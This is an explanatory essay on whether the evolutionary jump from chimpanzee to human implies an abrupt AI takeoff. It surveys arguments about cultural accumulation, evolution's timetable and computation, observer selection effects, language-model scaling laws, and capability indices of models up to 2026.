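A language model learns from text people have written, so it starts with much of the knowledge our ancestors took thousands of years to accumulate. One participant in the online discussion calls this a "culture overhang" and doubts that someone in 1950 with today's code and computers could have done much without the internet's text. The estimate that a human uses three to six times a chimpanzee's lifetime training compute doesn't include the compute that went into producing this knowledge.

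In the toy model, a system with chimpanzee capacity could learn 10,000 of the 12,000 units in the human store, for an ability of 10,000. Raising its capacity to the human level would increase its ability to 14,400, which is 1.44 times as high, compared with a gain of 1,440 times for our ancestors. If the cultural account is right, the chimpanzee-human gap is therefore weak evidence that a modest increase in compute would produce a large jump in a system that already has access to the human store.

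But the model assumes that a less capable learner can use nearly all of the store of human knowledge, and Gua and Viki could not. If the ability to use that knowledge appears suddenly at some level of capacity, developers could still see a jump when a system reaches that level. Results from successive language models can test this in a way that comparisons between primates can't.

A system that has learned what humans know must make its own discoveries to go further. It might accumulate them faster than people do, because developers can copy a trained model exactly, whereas each human has to learn from the beginning. In the toy model, copying raises *R* and leaves *c* unchanged, so the gain could be large even if extra compute added little to each system's capacity.

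## What the speed of human evolution shows

Animals with brains have existed for more than 500 million years, but our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees only six to seven million years ago. If natural selection needed hundreds of millions of years to produce an ape and only about 1% more time to produce a human, the last step seems to have required little search, whatever increase in brain size it involved.

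*Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?* estimates that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. It then says it would be ridiculous for computers to take fifteen years to get from a rat's level to a chimpanzee's but another thirty-five to reach the average human's. If AI progress followed the same ratio as evolution, the second stage would take a year and a half.

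But the last step, from chimpanzee to human, was much less exceptional in neuron number than in ability. A chimpanzee has about 140 times as many neurons as a rat, or seven doublings at a rate of one every seven million years. A human has about three times as many as a chimpanzee, or 1.6 doublings at a rate of one every three million years. By this rough measure, which treats living animals as stand-ins for ancestors, neuron number doubled only about twice as fast in the last step. The argument therefore depends on the claim that ability rose far more than neuron number did.

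The last step looks even quicker when measured in generations. At 25 years each, there have been about 260,000 generations since the split, which is about a quarter of one per cent of the 100 million that Worden estimated for the whole history of brains.

### The fossil timetable

Fossil skulls show roughly when the brain grew. The volumes below are approximate averages, and individual skulls vary widely.

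| Species | Lived (years ago) | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 370 cm³, from one skull |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.5 million | 600 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to 110,000 | 600 cm³ in some early skulls, over 1,000 cm³ in late ones |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000 to 200,000 | 1,200 cm³ |
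| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 to the present | 1,350 cm³ |

Brains grew little for the first few million years of human evolution, then tripled in size over roughly two million years, or 80,000 generations. That is an average increase of 0.0014% per generation. Even if individual ability rose a thousandfold over the same period, it grew by less than 0.01% per generation on average. The change was fast on a geological scale, but fossils show no sign of a sudden jump.

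Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, or roughly 480 generations, long after human brains had reached their modern size. The time from the first farms to the Moon landings therefore mostly reflects how fast culture developed, and is only weak evidence of how hard it was for evolution to produce the human brain.

Yudkowsky argued against steeply diminishing returns by pointing out that, in the fossil record, evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. On the usual dates, the earlier interval lasted a little over two million years and the later one about 1.6 million. This counts against the view that each gain in intelligence takes ten times as much evolution as the last, provided that the two gains were of similar size and that selection for intelligence was about equally strong throughout. Nobody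 can check either condition, and Yudkowsky called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified".

### Christiano's objection

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, disputed the step from evolution's timetable to AI's. His objection has become known as the changing selection pressures argument. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helps individuals leave descendants in their present conditions.
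2. For the ancestors of chimpanzees, designing technology, doing science and accumulating culture contributed little to this.
3. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore lie unused for millions of years.
4. Once conditions changed and the abilities began to pay, selection could take up those changes in quick succession.
5. AI developers select for usefulness all the time.
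6. They should therefore find each simple improvement early, while their systems are still weak, and usefulness should rise in small steps.

Greyhounds bred only for speed for a century may be poor at following a scent. If their breeders start selecting for scent as well, the dogs may improve quickly, because the easy improvements are still available. The breeders would not have seen this burst if they had selected for both traits from the start.

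Suppose there are ten simple changes, each of which doubles an animal's ability with technology. If evolution goes a long time without selecting for that ability and then selects for all ten changes almost at once, ability rises by a factor of 1,024. A developer who finds one of the same ten changes each year will see ability double each year.

Christiano adds that culture is worth much more to groups than to the individuals on whom selection mainly acts. Someone who passes on a useful technique may gain almost nothing from doing so. A skill's future value to distant descendants also can't make selection favour it now.

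Christiano accepts that simple changes to a chimpanzee would have made it far better at technology, but he denies that AI developers will ever be in the same position. If he is right, an AI with a chimpanzee's resources will already have most of the useful changes, so it will be much more useful than a chimpanzee and have a smaller jump ahead of it.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that the record still favours abrupt progress. Evolution moves by small changes, so if small changes produced a rapid rise in ability, there must be "cliffs", places where a slight change in a mind's design makes a large difference. Developers who look for the fastest improvement would be more likely to find cliffs than a process that was optimizing for something else. A commenter replied that selection for intelligence began late, and that progress may then have been continuous and fast only by evolutionary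 standards. The fossil record fits the reply better, since tens of thousands of small steps can add up to a large gain without any of them being a cliff.

### Whether developers would overlook simple changes too

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined the objection, focusing on culture. He reduced it to two questions: whether any simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He put the probability of a yes at 50% for the first and 30% for the second. If the objection needs both answers to be yes and the two are independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding as stated, though Ngo stressed that such numbers were very rough.

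Taken literally, his first question almost certainly has the answer yes, since some series of changes did turn an ape into a human. The open question is whether selection for culture alone would have worked on an animal that was otherwise like a chimpanzee. Ngo thought it plausible that strong artificial selection for a few thousand years, perhaps a hundred generations, could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

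He considered three explanations for why no other animal has culture like ours, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

- **Culture pays only for animals that are already capable in other ways (40%).** If an animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts about ten links on average, by the formula 1/(1 − *p*). At 95% it lasts twenty. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable.
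- **Culture would pay, but selection doesn't favour it directly (45%).** Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies.
- **Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other abilities (15%).** A human infant's capacity to learn language, for instance, may have needed a long history of selection for general thinking.

Only the explanation about selection clearly supports Christiano's view. In the other two, culture suddenly becomes valuable or attainable because of how minds work, so AI developers could see the same jump no matter how steadily they aim for usefulness. Ngo also doubted the explanation he rated highest. Animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite the same problems of trust, often starting among relatives, and it is hard to see why culture couldn't have started that way too.

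On his second question, Ngo pointed out that researchers also overlook things, as when the field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. He suspected that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. Developers today can take ideas from the human example, but they still don't understand how human intelligence works.

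An overlooked idea can matter more if it is found after compute has grown, provided it multiplies the value of that compute. Suppose an idea adds ten units of ability whatever the amount of compute. If extra compute has already taken a system from 10 units to 1,000, the idea adds only 1%. If the idea instead doubles the value of all compute, it adds ten units to a system at 10 and 1,000 units to a system at 1,000. Ngo thought that recent AI research was more like the second case, with ideas mainly making better use of compute.

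Developers may also fail to aim at usefulness directly. They can train a system only on something they can measure, then hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work, as happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its training rewarded predicting text, much as natural selection rewarded survival in a particular habitat. Christiano replies that the field as a whole still chooses between systems by how useful they are, even if each training run has a narrower target. His reply is reasonable for abilities that developers think to test, but weaker for abilities that nobody has thought of, which are the ones that matter here.

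### Yudkowsky's replies

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky's best reply was that humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either. Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and turned out to be general enough to design reactors. Since the mismatch between what selection favoured and what we now value exists for both humans and chimpanzees, it can't by itself explain why only humans can do physics. Some designs, once good enough at one set of problems, must also work on a very wide range of others.

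Christiano can accept that such designs exist. Making tools and learning from others are much closer to engineering than anything a chimpanzee's survival depends on, so for two million years selection may have favored abilities in our ancestors that were at least partly relevant to engineering. The existence of a general design also doesn't show that developers will find it late and all at once.

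Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He expected the path to look somewhat different when developers aim at generality, since evolution didn't. He also found it "very plausibly true" that AIs would become general while still less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he denied that several years of gradual progress must follow, because developers could give the new system a hundred times more compute. Such a system might also start with abilities that no early human had, such as writing code.

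They also differed over how much the human case should change anyone's beliefs. Christiano argued that if his account of selection was plausible beforehand, the observed jump can't be strong evidence that intelligence is unlike other technologies. If *q* is the probability of a jump like ours when intelligence improves smoothly under direct selection, seeing the jump multiplies the odds against smooth improvement by at most 1/*q*. The table starts from even odds.

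| Prior chance of Christiano's explanation (*q*) | Odds multiplied by at most | Highest resulting belief in abrupt improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 25% | 4 | 80% |
| 5% | 20 | 95% |

Yudkowsky replied that theories that explain away the few awkward cases often don't deserve a high prior probability. He thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default without ever saying what kind of AI would produce it. This is a fair complaint about detail, but the explanation based on changing selection doesn't look especially contrived. Traits often evolve quickly after conditions change, and anyone who set *q* as low as 5% would need to justify that separately.

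Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what the timing of human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky argued that the 10,000 years in which humans went from farming to building AI are very short in evolutionary time, so the equivalent interval for AI might be a month or less. Christiano replied that a new process overtakes an old one when the two are equally fast. Culture didn't become infinitely fast on arrival, he argued, and AI should likewise overtake human researchers at about the speed at which they already make progress. He therefore expected AI's impact to take something like a year to double at that point, not weeks. Yudkowsky asked when hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and neither of them gave a date. Without some way to convert generations into years of research, the fossil timetable can't show whether the equivalent interval for AI is a month or a decade.

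### Finding a design and running it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, separates finding a design from running it by distinguishing an outer algorithm, which searches for a design, from the inner algorithm that it finds. In evolution, the outer algorithm is natural selection acting on genomes, and the inner one is the way a brain learns and thinks during a lifetime. In AI, researchers do most of the outer search by trying different kinds of system, and the inner algorithm is how a system learns. Evolution's timetable is evidence about the outer search, while brain size is evidence about how much compute the inner algorithm needs.

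*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope, argues that learning within a lifetime and natural selection interacted in a way that AI training doesn't repeat. Each animal started learning from scratch and went through billions of learning steps. Then it died, almost everything it had learned was lost, and natural selection took a single step. Because learning was so much faster than natural selection, progress was bound to speed up sharply once learners could build on what earlier learners had discovered. AI developers train one model for a long time on a large store of human knowledge and don't discard its learning in this way, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate.

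Pope's argument offers an explanation for the human speed-up that doesn't depend on an especially good brain design. It is less persuasive for AI systems that might one day take over the researchers' part of the search, because that would create a new link between the levels.

### Evolution's total computation

How expensive was evolution's search? In a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the computation in all the nervous systems that have ever lived on the way from the earliest animals to modern humans. Her figure was about 10⁴¹ operations. It is roughly the product of three numbers:

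- 10²¹ animals alive at a typical moment
- 10⁴ operations per second in each, about right for a tiny worm
- 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years, which is the right order of magnitude for the history of nervous systems

The total computation evolution used is an upper estimate of how much a search for human-level intelligence would need. Evolution produced that intelligence without aiming at it, so the same amount should be enough for people who search for it deliberately. Cotra's forecast gave only 10% weight to the possibility that a search this large would be needed. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's Law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing.

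Most of the total comes from vast numbers of very simple animals, so we can learn little from it about the step from ape to human. To do a similar calculation for that step, suppose 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 6.5 million years, or 2 × 10¹⁴ seconds. Together, their brains would have performed 2 × 10³⁴ operations.

| What the computation covers | Operations |
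|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| The human line since the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| All animals on the way to humans | 10⁴¹ |

By this measure, the last step therefore accounts for only about one part in five million of the whole. A population ten times larger would raise that share to one part in 500,000.

Human evolution still took about twenty billion times as much computation as one lifetime of learning. A developer who copied evolution's method by training one human-sized system for each of our ancestors would need more than twenty billion training runs. The search was short for natural selection, but its speed doesn't show that a developer, who must run every trial, could repeat it with little compute.

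Developers can presumably do far better than natural selection, which wastes most of its trials. A child carries roughly 65 new mutations, so 26 billion births (100,000 in each of 260,000 generations) would have produced about 1.7 trillion. The human genome has only about nine billion possible single-letter changes, so each would have arisen about 180 times on average. Any single change that helped by itself was therefore easy to find, though many copies would have died out by chance. But there are more than 10¹⁹ possible pairs of changes, so a pair that helped only when both arose together in one child would probably never have appeared. The last step must have consisted mainly of changes that helped separately, or at least did little harm until a complementary change arose.

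The last step's share of evolution's total search also doesn't show how much compute developers would need if their AI lacks a comparable starting point. That step began with an ape's brain, which all the earlier search had produced.

### The observer selection effect

The argument so far assumes that human evolution was a typical run of the process, but it may have been a very lucky one. Imagine a million planets like the early Earth. On one theory, intelligent life arises on half of them, and on another it arises on only one. Whichever theory is true, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved. So the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is not, by itself, evidence that it evolved easily.

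In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that people who argue from evolution that AI is feasible had ignored this effect. They looked for ways to rescue the argument. The effect also undermines the idea that 10⁴¹ operations must be enough. If evolution produces intelligence on only one in a million planets like Earth, the expected number of operations for a search like evolution's is about a million times higher.

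How much damage the effect does depends on a disputed principle of reasoning:

- The self-sampling assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random member of all the observers who actually exist. Both theories in the example guarantee some observers, all of whom find that intelligence arose on their planet. Even odds between the theories remain even.
- The self-indication assumption tells people to reason as if they were a random member of all possible observers. The easy theory has 500,000 times as many inhabited planets, so it becomes 500,000 times as likely as the hard one.

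The self-indication assumption would restore the evolutionary argument almost completely. Critics dislike the assumption because it favours any theory that implies enough observers, however little other evidence supports that theory.

Evidence from other animals can be used under either assumption. We had to find ourselves on a planet where our own ancestors evolved, but it could easily have lacked clever octopuses or crows, since neither is an ancestor of ours. Their abilities are therefore some evidence of how readily evolution produces such abilities. The octopus's line separated from ours much earlier than the birds' did, when the common ancestor of octopuses and humans was something like a flatworm.

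Shulman concludes in a set of slides that octopus, crow and elephant intelligence was relatively easy to evolve from that ancestor. This leaves three possibilities. Human intelligence may also be fairly easy to evolve. It may be a hard step from the level that octopuses, crows and chimpanzees have reached. Or the ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which benefited octopuses and crows too. That would be one of the lucky accidents that observers are bound to find in their past.

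### Whether the last step was hard

Other animals give no direct evidence of how likely the last step was, from a chimpanzee's level of intelligence to ours, because none of them has taken it. We also can't tell from our own existence whether it took luck, since nobody would be asking the question if our ancestors had stayed at a chimpanzee's level. This selection effect applies to the last step as fully as it does to the origin of life, but it doesn't prevent us from finding out how long the step took.

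Suppose an angler catches a salmon once in a thousand days on average, and we hear only from anglers who caught one within a single day. Their catches will be spread evenly over that day. If the average wait were a million days, the catches would be spread in the same way. In general, if a step happens at a constant rate λ, and we know that it happened within a time *T*, the chance that it happened within a shorter time *t* is

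(1 − e^(−λ*t*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

which approaches *t*/*T* as the step gets harder. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this kind of reasoning to the study of evolution in 1983, and timing is among the evidence that Shulman and Bostrom examine.

Suppose animals reached roughly an ape's level of intelligence 25 million years ago, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years. If the step from there to human-level intelligence were extremely hard, it would happen within 25 million years on only about 2.5% of the planets where it happens at all. If the step took ten million years on average, the figure would be 92%. The early date therefore favours the second hypothesis over the first by nearly forty to one.

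This is the best form of the argument from time, because it allows for the selection effect, but it depends on the length of the window. If the step also needed a rare combination of free hands, social living and a changing climate, which might have lasted only thirty million years, then even a hard step would have had to come early if it came at all, and its date would show very little about how hard it was.

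The failure of other lineages to reach human-level intelligence is also evidence about how hard the step is. If, to use invented numbers, ten lineages each spent twenty million years at about an ape's level and only one went further, that is one success in a combined 200 million years. A planet with many clever animals could then produce human-level intelligence quickly even if the step would be slow for any one lineage. This example can't show whether the other nine lineages failed because the right changes were hard to find or because, as Christiano argues, natural selection would not have favored those changes.

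## Whether artificial neural networks follow the same relation

The argument also needs premise 5, that artificial systems gain ability from added resources in roughly the way primates did. Engineers can test the effect of added resources more directly than biologists can, because they can train the same kind of network at many sizes and compare their abilities.

### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. The loss is the average error over a large sample of text.

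The best-known scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper whose authors trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The second term is the extra error from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited training data. The published values were 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A*, 410.7 for *B*, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

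To test their results, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, so tripling both increases compute ninefold.

| Part of the predicted error | 2022 formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error (*E*) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
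| From limited size | 0.083, falling to 0.057 | 0.081, falling to 0.056 |
| From limited data | 0.163, falling to 0.120 | 0.075, falling to 0.050 |
| Total | 1.94, falling to 1.87 | 1.97, falling to 1.92 |

Under the 2022 formula, nine times the compute raises the typical probability the model gives the right token from about 14% to about 15%.

The corrected column comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), for which Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart. The 2022 formula fitted these points badly because the original team had rounded the formula's values too heavily and their fitting program had stopped before it found the best ones. The 2022 formula also implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected formula gives about 20, in line with the 20 used for Chinchilla itself.

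Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the ratio of 20 also holds despite an ambiguity of up to 15% in the original parameter counts. The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted it to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The worked example is also an extrapolation, since its formula was fitted to models with at most 16 billion parameters.

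### What a small fall in error can mean

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.87 can reflect large gains in ability, because loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict or don't depend on any interesting skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it a 99% chance has learned arithmetic, but its loss falls by less than 0.005. A fall of 0.07 could therefore reflect about 15 such skills. It could also come from slightly better guesses about names and stock phrases, without any new skill.

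Long tasks can magnify a small improvement. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 13% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish 37% of the time. On a five-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90% to 95%.

Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter as many parameters and about four times as much data. The formula predicts a slightly lower error for Chinchilla, by 0.05 with the 2022 values and 0.02 with the corrected ones. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla scored 11 points higher on a test of school reading comprehension, but only three points higher on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. It did slightly worse than Gopher in four of the 57 exam subjects.

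A scaling law for loss therefore can't settle premise 5, because it doesn't measure how much ability increases with each fall in error. The comparison with Gopher also counts against reading the premise as a claim about size alone, since the model that outperformed Gopher was a quarter of its size.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI scaling is shockingly impressive, because language models have improved very fast, but also shockingly unimpressive, because each steady gain has required multiplying the compute. OpenAI used about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each noticeably better than the model before, and each took about 70 times as much compute.

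Ord finds the same pattern in the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020. On one OpenAI chart, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy (2²⁰ is about a million). Computer scientists would normally call a problem that scales this badly intractable. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this scaling. They were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but the next improvement still required multiplying compute by the same factor.

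By the earlier estimate, a human's lifetime training compute is three to six times a chimpanzee's. If every such increase brought a gain as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, the 5,000-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have brought five to eight of those gains. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, but GPT-2 could already write grammatical sentences, and GPT-4 still fell short of human experts in many fields. At least over that range, language models gained ability much more slowly than the simplest version of the argument requires.

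One of several replies to Ord is that the reciprocal of loss is a poor measure of accuracy, because some error is unavoidable. If the unavoidable part, *E*, is about 1.8, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3. A better measure is how quickly the avoidable part shrinks. Under the corrected formula, with model size and data growing together, the avoidable part is proportional to compute to the power of −0.18. Halving it therefore takes about 50 times as much compute, which is still a large increase but far less than a million times as much.

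One participant in the online debate replies more generally that the logarithm of compute is the natural scale for intelligence. A model's success rate on a typical test follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve if we plot it against the logarithm of compute, but a lopsided one if we plot it against compute itself. Psychologists get similar S-shaped curves when they plot people's success on a test question against IQ. Needing exponentially more compute for each equal step in intelligence would then be partly a result of how we measure the steps. Another participant objects that people design tests to be neither too easy nor too hard for current models, so the shape of the curves may reflect the tests more than intelligence.

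Ord himself replies that a system's usefulness may rise much faster than its scores, and that developers still had plenty of room to spend more. Investors could therefore be right to pay for scaling even though each improvement cost far more than the last. He adds that the human mind learns from much less text than a language model does, so more efficient methods must exist. If someone found one while very large data centres were already running, AI systems could suddenly become much more capable.

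### Millidge's puzzle about human differences

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, raised a related problem in a blog post. Scaling laws imply that a modest change in size makes very little difference to performance. Human brains are all about the same size, so if such a law governed human ability, the differences between people should be almost undetectable, yet people differ enormously in what they can work out.

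Under the Chinchilla formula, making a 70-billion-parameter model 10% larger, with the same training data, lowers its predicted error by only about 0.003. Millidge thinks human neuron counts vary less than twofold. The few published counts for the cortex vary more than that, but even doubling the model's size would lower its predicted error by less than 0.02.

He considers four explanations:

- At the human level, a great many tasks may become possible with each tiny fall in error, so a small difference in error produces a large difference in ability.
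- The differences between people may really be tiny. IQ tests leave out the tasks that nearly everyone can do and the ones that nobody can.
- People may differ for reasons unrelated to size, such as harmful mutations that make signals in the brain noisier.
- Some people's brains may have a better fine-scale design, which would change the constants in the formula.

Millidge favours a combination of the first and third explanations, with some contribution from the second. The evidence on brain volume supports the third over the first. If people differed in intelligence mainly because small differences in brain size had large effects, brain volume would predict IQ well, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

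If true, the first explanation would help the chimpanzee argument, because a threefold enlargement could then make a very large number of tasks possible. The third and fourth would not help it, because they imply that two networks of the same size can differ greatly in ability. How much a developer has enlarged a system would then be a poor guide to how good it will be.

### The record since GPT-4

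To test premise 5 we need a measure of ability that works across many models. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* (here *D* no longer stands for data), and assume that

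score = σ(*a* × (*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Models that have taken several tests link those tests together, so we can compare two models that never took the same one. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

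The method uses no information about compute, so it doesn't build in the relation we want to check. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Meta's Llama models come close to a controlled experiment on size, because Meta released several sizes at once, with similar designs and similar amounts of training text. Training compute therefore rose roughly in proportion to size. The scores here are from Epoch AI.

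| Family | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain per tripling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 7 billion parameters, ECI 96 | 65 billion, ECI 110 | 7 points |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | 7 billion, ECI 98 | 70 billion, ECI 114 | 7 points |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 8 billion, ECI 115 | 405 billion, ECI 129 | 4 points |

A model three times as large therefore scores about four to seven points higher, although individual scores are uncertain by several points. OpenAI's models gained about five points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, released four months apart. The improvement from tripling a model's size is real, but far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

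How impressive this gain is depends again on the units. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. Tripling a model's size would then multiply its horizon by between 1.7 and 2.7, so task length would grow almost as fast as compute. By this measure, the returns look far better than Ord's 20th power. However, the correspondence between points and horizons comes from leading models and may not hold for small ones.

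### Separating compute from better methods

Size predicts capability much less well across models from different developers. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B were released within three weeks of each other in September 2023, and both have an ECI of 112, although Falcon has about 26 times as many parameters. Similarly, the jackdaws matched the gorillas on the cylinder task. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that models with more training compute do better on two tests, but that newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

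A model's size has also become a poor guide to its training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers now train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

The leading models show how much depends on method.

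| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Less than 3 times GPT-4's | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10 times GPT-4's, in pre-training | 138 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than 3 times GPT-4's | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5's | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Unpublished | 162 |
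| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Unpublished | 162 |

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 mainly scaled up this stage, and it scored about 11 points above GPT-4. The Llama families imply a gain of 8 to 15 points for ten times the compute, so GPT-4.5 did about as well as its size suggests. The blogger tmychow reached the same conclusion in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* by extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models. However, if better algorithms had also made compute three times as effective each year, GPT-4.5 should have gained more than it did. The returns to pre-training may have been shrinking, or its algorithmic gains may have been smaller than Epoch's average.

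The o3 model gained 21 points over GPT-4 with less than three times the training compute. Tripling the compute accounts for at most seven points, so at least about two-thirds of the gain must have come from something else.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher.

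Epoch attributes this to OpenAI finding a better use for its compute. Developers first pre-train a model, then post-train it to shape what it does with its knowledge. Until 2024 they typically used about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. A different kind of post-training produced the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that this let developers match an earlier model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustrative example, a developer could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

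The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides a cleaner example. It made its reasoning model R1 by giving more post-training to the base model behind DeepSeek-V3. R1 is the same size as V3, but it came out less than a month later and scored about seven points higher. Tripling model size brought a similar gain in the early Llama families. R1's improvement looks more like the redesign form of premise 4 than the size-alone form.

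But GPT-5 doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. Reasoning models use more compute to produce each answer, and the training figures don't include it. Epoch's estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it on experiments. These experiments are part of the search for better methods, and finding the new method may have taken more compute than it saved in any one model.

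The improvement in method also seems to have changed the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. The best scores among reasoning models have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models.

Outsiders can't extend this analysis to the leading closed models of 2026, because the developers haven't published how much compute they used for training. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI hasn't released a figure for GPT-6 Astra that could confirm this. The 12-point difference between GPT-5 and the best models of mid-2026 could have come from more compute, better methods or both.

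The record supports a modest version of premise 5. Within one design, ability rises smoothly with compute, and the gains so far have been useful and fairly predictable. The larger jumps have come when developers changed how they used the compute.

### Whether any model was ever at a chimpanzee's level

The claim that artificial neural networks follow the same relation is about how much more compute an AI at the chimpanzee's level would need to reach human level. It is hard to identify any system that was ever at that starting level.

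Chimpanzees climb, build nests and crack nuts with stones, but they can't write a sentence. AI developed these kinds of abilities in nearly the opposite order. GPT-2 was writing grammatical English in 2019, when no robot could climb trees as well as a chimpanzee. By 2025 language models were doing useful programming. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a working operating system in eight days, starting from an empty folder and coordinating more than a thousand copies of itself.

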